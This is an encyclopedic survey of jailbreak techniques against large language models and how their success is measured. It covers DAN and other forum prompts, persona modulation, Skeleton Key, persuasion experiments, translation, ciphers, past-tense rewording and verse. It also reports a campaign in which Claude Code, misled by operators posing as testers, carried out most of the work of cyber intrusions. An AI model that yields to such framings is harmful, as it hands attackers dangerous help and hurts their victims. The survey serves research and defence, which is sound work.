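# Jailbreak techniques against large language models

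## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a generative AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or writing disinformation. Most jailbreaks are text, though images and recorded speech can also work. ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Academic researchers, security firms and AI developers have since begun looking for them too. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

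### Why a model refuses at all

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text until its predictions are good, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to decline some of them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the usual method, which steers the model towards replies that human raters, or a second model standing in for them, score highly. A reply in which the model declines a request is called a refusal.

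Developers add other layers of protection, such as a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Many companies also run safety classifiers, separate detectors that can block an input or an output.

The model, however, does not process these instructions separately from other text. It receives the system prompt, the user's question and any document the user pastes in as one sequence of tokens. As David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, "there is only ever 'next token'". A refusal is therefore a continuation that safety training has made likely after certain kinds of text, and a jailbreak is text that makes some other continuation more likely than a refusal.

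### Prompt injection and fine-tuning

Two other attacks are often called jailbreaks too. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The request need not be harmful in itself, and the model's safety training may not apply to it. The victim here is the recruiter, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and is trying to get the model to break the developer's rules.

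The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. Usage has not settled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from the organisations OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks use crafted input and a hidden instruction can itself contain a jailbreak. But the two need different remedies. An application can limit the damage of an injection by denying the model access to sensitive tools while it reads strangers' emails, but this does not stop a user from getting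 a forbidden answer for himself.

Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning is different from jailbreaking it. Anyone who has a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, separate attacks that alter weights or training data from attacks that alter only the input. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, which reviews 272 studies and in its latest revision covers work up to May 2026, also treat malicious fine-tuning as a distinct threat rather than a stronger sort of prompt. Fine-tuning requires far more control over the model than prompting does, and once it has worked, the attacker no longer needs a jailbreak.

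### Two explanations

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a cleverly worded prompt can defeat safety training, and most later work starts from them.

The first is competing objectives. A model's training rewards it for predicting text well, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction looks harmless, so the model's training to follow instructions favours obeying it. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, because in ordinary writing people who agree to help seldom decline in the next sentence.

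The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore have learned to read an unusual encoding or a rare language without seeing any examples of harmful requests being refused in that form. It can interpret such a request, but the refusal behaviour it learned from other examples does not carry over.

To test the idea, the three researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming and tried them with 30 methods, some of them controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and see outputs. They read and labelled the replies by hand. When the requests were sent undisguised, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer in 3% of cases and Claude in none.

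The most telling results come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, while the opposite rules worked on none. Both results fit the competing objectives explanation, though with only 32 requests, the first comparison is between seven successes and two.

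The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is a comparison between models. Requests written in a common computer encoding succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo they succeeded 3% of the time, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the input. The stronger models were more vulnerable because they could read the encoding but their safety training had not covered it.

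No single simple method worked on most requests. Combinations did much better, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model. On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Training against a known trick helped only with that trick. Role-play prompts that did well on GPT-4 failed completely on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, but other methods still worked on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself and that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they guard.

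This evidence supports the two explanations but does not prove them. The companies did not publish their training data, so the researchers could confirm their account only indirectly, as they acknowledge. The categories are also broad. Many prompts use both mechanisms, and it is easy to assign a jailbreak to one or the other after it has worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation again and reported evidence for it.

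The explanations are at least testable. If an attack works because of competing objectives, removing the pressure to comply while keeping the rest of the prompt should weaken it. If it works because of mismatched generalisation, it should fail on models too weak to understand the input, work on models that understand it, and become less effective once safety training includes such inputs.

### Attack success rate

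Jailbreak experiments involve an attacker that writes the prompt, a target that answers it, and a judge that decides whether the attack worked. Each can be a person or a model. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge reports success, given a stated number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when researchers usually count requests. A request can count as a full success even if only one of 50 attempts worked.

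That makes the number of tries decisive, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random and the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
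|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model, against 31% for an older method. Their method drew 392 answers for each request and selected the most promising, while the older method drew only one. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance per try would score close to 100%, so the two figures cannot show which method is better.

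Repeating a plain request many times can succeed almost as often as using a jailbreak method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a method that needs 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain repetitions before its design gets credit.

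The formula applies to one request at a time, and putting an average into it overestimates success. If half the requests in a set have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is 2%, for which the formula gives a success rate of about 87% after 100 tries. The actual rate is about 49%, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. A defender therefore cannot use an average one-try rate to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. That requires making the repeated tries or estimating the chance separately for each request.

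### Judges and their errors

The earliest automatic judges searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. By that standard, a rambling, evasive or useless answer counts as a jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, encountered this problem when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. One published example, truncated in print, had looked like bomb-making instructions, but GPT-4's full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

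They built a set of 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. StrongREJECT compared its judge and seven others with five paid labellers, who rated 1,361 answers from four models. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average on the same 0 to 1 scale, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the labellers' ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT's main version overstated success by 0.01, as did HarmBench, a judge that another group had trained for the purpose.

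The study also found that jailbreaks themselves can make a model's answers worse, which helps explain the empty answers. One of the four models, Dolphin, is a version of the open model Mixtral that its makers trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin already answers harmful requests, a jailbreak can change its score only by changing the quality of its answers. Across 37 methods, those that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o's scores on a harmless general-knowledge test fell in the same way when the researchers wrapped the test questions in jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues had not scored quality, and said only that the answers they obtained often seemed informative.

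Most individual jailbreaks were weaker than their inventors reported, but the models were still easy to break for someone with access to all 37 methods. When Souly and colleagues picked the best method for each request, the average score on three safety-trained models was 0.95 or higher.

A judge can distort a comparison between two models even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. With the first model, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so it reports 60%. These error rates are inferred from the example's totals. Differences like these can arise just because one model declines requests in an unusual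 way. The paper that introduced one attack reports that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones.

Judges have improved since phrase matching, but their errors are still too large to ignore. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each, agreed with people on 92% and 95% of the answers. StrongREJECT came second, with about 90% and 93%. The judge from a popular benchmark, JailbreakBench, agreed with people on 86% of the second set, but they disagreed with it on 35% of the answers it marked as successes. Both sets are in English and contain answers from models that were old by 2026, and each set was made by a team that had built one of the six judges.

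JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes. Such errors hardly matter when the target model is weak, but they could account for nearly the whole reported success rate of attacks on a model that is almost never jailbroken. Repeated tries make the problem worse. If the errors fell at random, 100 failed tries would yield at least one false success more than 99% of the time. In practice, judges recognise a flat refusal more reliably than a vague answer, so the true inflation is smaller. Still, when the reported rate is very high after many tries, a person needs to read the answers that were judged successful.

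### When two rates can be compared

Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models with a fixed set of 100 requests, and recorded every setting. Their rule is to compare results only when the model, attack, defence, requests, judge and the settings of each are the same, apart from the one thing being compared.

Data from Hong and colleagues show how much seemingly minor choices can change the measured success rate. In one attack, a helper model writes part of the prompt, and swapping the helper changed the success rate against the same target from 27% to 61%. They then ran the HarmBench judge twice on the same saved answers from that experiment. When the judge was given the attacker's full prompt with each answer, it labeled 83% to 94% of the answers harmful, depending on the helper. When it was given the original plain request instead, it labeled 3% to 18% harmful. Hong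 and colleagues did not check the labels against human readers, so we can't tell whether either range is accurate.

A success rate also depends on whether the test requests are actually harmful. Of the 160 "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' study, several would not break any company's rules; one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activity and found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine has not clearly failed, so a high success rate on such a set reflects the choice of requests more than any weakness in the model.

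A low attack success rate can also be misleading. In Hong and colleagues' test, Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests and to an average of 25% once attackers had disguised them. The disguises lowered the rate without making the model safer, because it often could not interpret the request. Reports should therefore give the rate for undisguised requests alongside every attack success rate. An average over many attacks can also hide a highly effective one. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in under 5% of cases on average, but the single best method succeeded in 42%. All these tests used one message at a time, so they don't measure how models behave in long conversations.

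Even a perfect match does not show how much harm an answer could do, which separate severity scales measure. Results can also become outdated, because a company can change a hosted model without notice. For this reason, Wei and colleagues gathered each model's answers within six days, and Hong and colleagues attach a date to every result from a hosted model instead of treating it as a lasting property.

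## Role-play and persuasion: from "Do Anything Now" to the Wharton experiments

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that gathered users' discoveries, reports that users had found several ways around ChatGPT's safeguards by the evening of its release in November 2022. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* describes a second round of attempts about a week later. OpenAI seemed to have blocked some methods by then, but variants still worked.

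The best known of these early jailbreaks asked ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. A Reddit user called walkerspider posted it on 15 December 2022, according to Know Your Meme. Walkerspider, an electrical engineering student, told Business Insider that the prompt took him about an hour. Other users were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, but he wanted a neutral one because he thought the restrictions also blocked material that should have been allowed. Users soon got DAN to produce slurs and conspiracy theories, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. In a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reposted, DAN blames the CIA for killing John F. Kennedy.

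Users kept rewriting the DAN prompt as OpenAI patched ChatGPT. By early 2023 it was on its fifth version, which added an imaginary scoring system to keep ChatGPT in the role. According to Futurism, the prompt's author still complained that ChatGPT would drop the character if a request was too obvious.

### Jailbreak prompts on public forums

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts by hand and almost always agreed. Most of the contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

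The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups. Most were tiny, but 11 had at least nine prompts each. The original DAN and its close copies form the earliest of these large groups. Prompts in other groups put the model in a fictional world, had it answer in two opposing voices, or claimed that the conversation was exempt from the usual ethical rules. One group, which the researchers call "Advanced", combined several such techniques, and its prompts were about twice as long as DAN's. Prompt length correlated only weakly with success, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

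For the main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each large group and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from illegal activity to legal advice. They tried every combination five times on each of six models. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms. The table gives the share of successful replies for three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch.

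| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Average over 55 jailbreak prompts | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The rate for plain questions is high because GPT-3.5 seldom refused questions on some of the restricted subjects. It answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying. Jailbreak prompts lowered that to 90%, mainly because GPT-3.5 refused questions that did not suit some of the characters it was playing. The prompts' effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the average prompt raised the success rate from 5% to 52% and the best one raised it to 100%. GPT-4 was about as vulnerable as GPT-3.5, and prompts that users had written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other companies.

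Popular prompts circulated for a long time. The small groups of prompts lasted 42 days on average, and the large ones 208 days. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. These figures measure how long people shared a prompt, not necessarily how long it worked. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One group's prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

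The version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023 blocked most of the collected prompts. It even refused to add one and one when the question was inside a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, whatever the user asked. Lightly rewording the prompts got around it and raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Three prompts from the smaller, less popular groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

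### Why a character changes the answers

A language model learns from text by many kinds of speakers, so a description of the speaker is strong evidence about what comes next. A villain in a thriller, for example, talks differently from a help desk agent. Safety training makes refusals likely in the assistant's usual voice, but a persona prompt requires a different voice. Training the model to follow instructions strengthens this effect, because staying in character is one of the instructions (the competing objectives explanation).

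Developers cannot simply block role-play, because people use it for games, fiction and language practice. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests to play a character or tell a story.

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) tested characters chosen for the task, such as a propagandist for disinformation, rather than a general-purpose rebel like DAN. GPT-4 invented the characters and wrote the prompts, so a batch of 45 answers cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes. The researchers covered 43 categories of harm and used another GPT-4 prompt to judge the answers. The attack raised the share of answers judged harmful from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open model Vicuna-33B, and from 1.40% to 61.03%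 on Claude 2. The true rates were probably higher, because the judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample that people had labelled.

The low starting rates can reflect harmless answers as well as refusals, because some of the published test questions are harmless on their face. One asks about the roles of men and women in society. When given a suitable character, GPT-4 replied that men are natural leaders and that women belong at home. The highest rates across the three models were for xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%), where the character's opinions are the harm. The automated results are therefore good evidence that a persona changes what a model says, but weaker evidence that it makes the model reveal dangerous knowledge.

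When a person adjusted the characters and continued the conversation, Shah and colleagues' method drew harmful answers to almost every request, including instructions for making drugs and a bomb. Each attack took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for writing everything by hand. The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing and withheld the prompts.

### Skeleton Key

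A jailbreak can also try to change the model's rules without giving it a persona. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) describes one that Microsoft found. The user asks the model to keep its guidelines but add a rule that it should answer every request and put a warning on anything harmful. In some versions, the user also claims to be a trained researcher. Once the model accepts the change, the user can ask for forbidden material directly.

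In tests in April and May 2024, the technique worked on seven models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Microsoft wrote that the models complied fully on subjects including explosives and bioweapons, but it published no success rates or attempt counts. The technique plausibly works because safety training rewards warnings as well as refusals, so a model asked to comply can add a warning instead of refusing or ignoring the danger.

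GPT-4 refused the request when it came in a user's message but complied when it came in the system prompt, which most applications don't let users edit. Microsoft saw this as a sign that GPT-4 was successfully separating the two kinds of instruction.

Microsoft told the other companies before publishing and updated its own Copilot assistants. It recommended four layers of protection to developers:

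- a filter on inputs
- a system prompt that tells the model to reject attempts to undermine its rules
- a filter on outputs
- a separate AI system that watches for repeated abuse

The output filter has an advantage against role-play in general, because a recipe for explosives reads much the same whatever story came before it. The monitoring system is useful because it runs separately from the main model, so the attacker's instructions do not influence it.

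### The Wharton experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can be persuaded by tactics that work on people, such as flattery, citing experts and asking for something small first. Most of the team was at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and it included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for the seven principles of persuasion that the study used.

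The Wharton researchers ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each conversation asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. Half the conversations used a principle of persuasion, and half used a neutral prompt of similar length and tone. The model complied with 33.3% of the neutral prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

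The team now calls that study preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, May 2026), covers 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The requests were for help making six regulated substances, and compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

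In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the neutral prompts and the second for the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What it appeals to | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Regulated substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | an expert's standing | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | having agreed to something smaller | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | praise | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
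| Reciprocity | a favour already done | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | shortage of time | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | what other people do | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | a shared identity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |
| All seven | | 28% → 67% | 39% → 77% | 35% → 51% |

GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine 1% of the time after one neutral prompt and nearly 100% of the time after another. Incidental wording could therefore matter more than persuasion did, so the table cannot show which principle is strongest, and the researchers warn against ranking them. There is stronger evidence that persuasion raises compliance. It did so in 13 of the 14 comparisons in 2025. In 2026 it did so for every principle on every model, and 19 of those 21 increases were statistically significant.

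The size of the effect depends heavily on the request and the model. In the 2025 study, adding three more insults and two more drugs cut the average gain from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only half of the conversations. In the other half, the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused, so persuasion could make little difference.

The requests in the 2025 study were also mild. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that they had tested "minor guardrails". One of the added drugs was naproxen, an ordinary painkiller. The 2026 substances were more serious, but after a trial run the team kept only those for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it doesn't show whether persuasion works on requests that a model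 always refuses. The automatic judge rated an answer as full if it gave a synthesis with specifics such as quantities or temperatures, and did not assess whether the chemistry would work.

Some of the publicity overstated the result. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* highlighted an appeal to shared identity that raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on one steroid from 6% to 66%, but the average gain for that principle was 22 percentage points. The article also says that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. In the pooled figures, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.9 and the compliance rate by a factor of 1.45.

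Meincke and colleagues do not claim to know why persuasion works, but they suggest that models learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that human raters then reward polite, cooperative answers. Commitment may work for the simpler reason that once a conversation contains one compliant answer, another is likely to follow. This also helps explain why gradual escalation works in long conversations. Other principles may work partly by providing evidence that a request is innocent, since this is more likely if an expert backs the request or many people make it. The experiments do not separate the effect of such evidence from that of social pressure.

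Reasoning did not remove the effect, though the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery. The effect was much smaller in 2026 than in 2025, but the models, the requests and the rating scale had all changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

### An earlier study with higher success rates

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, had already reported much higher rates on more harmful requests. They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to rewrite requests with them. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their first set when they were worded plainly, but rewritten versions succeeded in all 14 categories of harm. Logical argument and the backing of an authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats did poorly. On another 50 requests, the method succeeded for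 92% on both Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4, and for 94% on GPT-3.5. The judge counted only answers with the highest harm score as successes.

Those percentages reflect many more attempts per request than Wharton's. Zeng and colleagues went through all 40 techniques up to ten times, stopping at the first success, so a request could receive up to 400 different prompts. With that many tries, even a very small chance per prompt can produce a high success rate. The actual chance was often much higher, and some techniques succeeded more than 60% of the time in certain categories on GPT-3.5. Still, the 92% is the success rate for an attacker who keeps trying, whereas Wharton's 51% is the compliance rate in single conversations.

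Zeng and colleagues also suggested that stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better, but their evidence is slight. After three rounds, GPT-4 had complied with 44 of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 with 43. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 had complied with one more than GPT-4.

None of Zeng's 50 requests succeeded against Claude 2 in three rounds, although Shah and colleagues had obtained harmful answers from it 61% of the time. The two results are compatible because Shah's questions were often innocuous and the judge looked for any harmful content, while Zeng's requests were openly harmful and a response had to get the top score to count. Neither figure alone shows how robust Claude 2 was.

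Existing defences worked poorly against persuasive prompts. Some alter the input at random and check whether the output changes, which suits attacks made of meaningless characters. They barely affected persuasive prompts, which read like normal prose. Having a model rephrase each prompt first worked better, lowering the success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 but only to 60% on GPT-4. Zeng's rewriting model produced single messages, whereas the attackers in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* held conversations.

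### Posing as security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a real attack in which the operators began by assuming a false identity. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

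Claude's safety training should have prevented it from helping. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was taking part in defensive testing. "The key was role-play", Anthropic wrote, referring to the role the human operators played. The operators also divided the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic did not publish their messages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each tactic contributed.

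Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in mainly to approve major steps. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days, notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

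A false professional identity is harder to train against than DAN because real security testers do ask for help breaking into systems, with their clients' permission, whereas no honest user needs an AI without rules. A model cannot confirm that permission from the conversation alone, and training it to refuse all these requests would take a useful tool away from defenders. Developers therefore have reason to check users' identities outside the conversation and to monitor account activity over time, as Anthropic did here.

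### Role-play on newer models

The 2026 Wharton study shows that framing still affects fairly recent models, but it provides less evidence about role-play. Some of its prompts set a fictional scene, which the neutral and persuasive versions generally shared, so the 16-point gain reflects the added persuasion, not the fiction. The three models tested are also smaller than their makers' best, and stronger ones have appeared since.

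Stock jailbreaks now do poorly on average against well-defended models. Hong and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2, although the best single method still did far better than average. Lennart Meincke, who led the Wharton work, expects persuasion to remain somewhat effective. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he would "be surprised if the problem ever goes away completely".

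## The same request in another language, tense or verse

Role-play and persuasion surround a request with reasons to comply. A simpler kind of jailbreak leaves out the reasons and changes the form of the request. Take a harmless question, "How do you make vinegar?" It can become:

- in French, "Comment fait-on du vinaigre ?"
- in the past tense, "How did people make vinegar?"
- in verse, "The summer's wine has lost its sweetness now; / what turned it into vinegar, and how?"

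A capable model can answer a request put in another language, another tense or verse. If the subject is forbidden, the model should refuse the request in all these forms, but its safety training may have consisted largely of plain requests in English. Since 2023 researchers have tested this kind of mismatched generalisation on one form after another.

### Translation and ciphers, 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent each translation to GPT-4 once, translated the answer back into English and labelled it by hand. In English, under 1% of the requests succeeded. Four of the languages were "low-resource", meaning that little training text is available in them, and requests in the most effective of these succeeded 53% of the time. At least one of the four low-resource translations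 worked for 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for translations into four widely used languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

Yong and colleagues also tried an older technique on the same version of GPT-4, the computer encoding that Wei and colleagues had used. It worked on only 0.2% of the requests, and they supposed that OpenAI had added a safeguard against it.

GPT-4 understood the low-resource languages imperfectly. In two of the four, about two-thirds of its answers were unclear, and it sometimes took a request for a "script" to mean a stage play. Its harmful answers were also less detailed than those it gave to a popular English jailbreak. Souly and colleagues could not reproduce the study's Scots Gaelic result. The translated prompts are therefore better evidence that GPT-4 failed to refuse than that it gave useful help.

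In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) wrote to GPT-4 in ciphers and character codes instead of another human language, had it reply in the same way, and collected one answer per request. On 199 English requests about crime, the share of unsafe answers rose from zero in plain text to 73% in the most effective cipher. GPT-3.5 could not produce a sensible reply in that cipher. Letter-by-letter ciphers that the researchers had invented also failed, apparently because the models had never seen them in pretraining. Both failures fit the mismatched generalisation explanation.

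But the prompts also gave GPT-4 a role and showed it sample exchanges with harmful answers. When Yuan and colleagues swapped those samples for harmless ones, the best cipher's rate fell from 73% to 26%. A plain-English version with a role and harmful samples but no cipher reached 71%, so the cipher was only part of the cause. Claude 2 understood one of the codes well enough to hold a conversation in it, yet gave no unsafe answers in it.

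### The past tense, 2024

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% with one rewording and 88% with up to 20. A second judge model put the rate with up to 20 rewordings at 65%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 attempts raised the rate from 0% to 53%.

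Future-tense questions worked less often than past-tense ones, succeeding for 61% of requests on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the same number of attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models' safety training may have included more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

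Results from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, give the second reason some support. The method succeeded for 78% of requests within 20 attempts. In successful cases, summaries of the o1 models' reasoning included the possibility that a request was harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. Changing the tense also changes the meaning slightly. Someone who asks how people used to do something may only be curious, so a general answer is not always a failure.

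### The poetry study, 2025

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested prompts written in verse on 25 models from nine developers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025). The team works with Icaro Lab, which MLex describes as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the AI safety evaluation company DEXAI.

The researchers first wrote 20 poems, in English and Italian, asking for help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or getting an AI system out of human control. Each model received each poem once, and on average 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while GPT-5 nano gave none.

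A larger test used 1,200 English requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote the requests in verse. Each of the 25 models received every request once in prose and once in verse, which produced about 60,000 answers. The average attack success rate was 8% for prose and 43% for verse.

The last column of the table averages the study's results for each developer's models.

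| Developer | Benchmark requests in prose | The same requests in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

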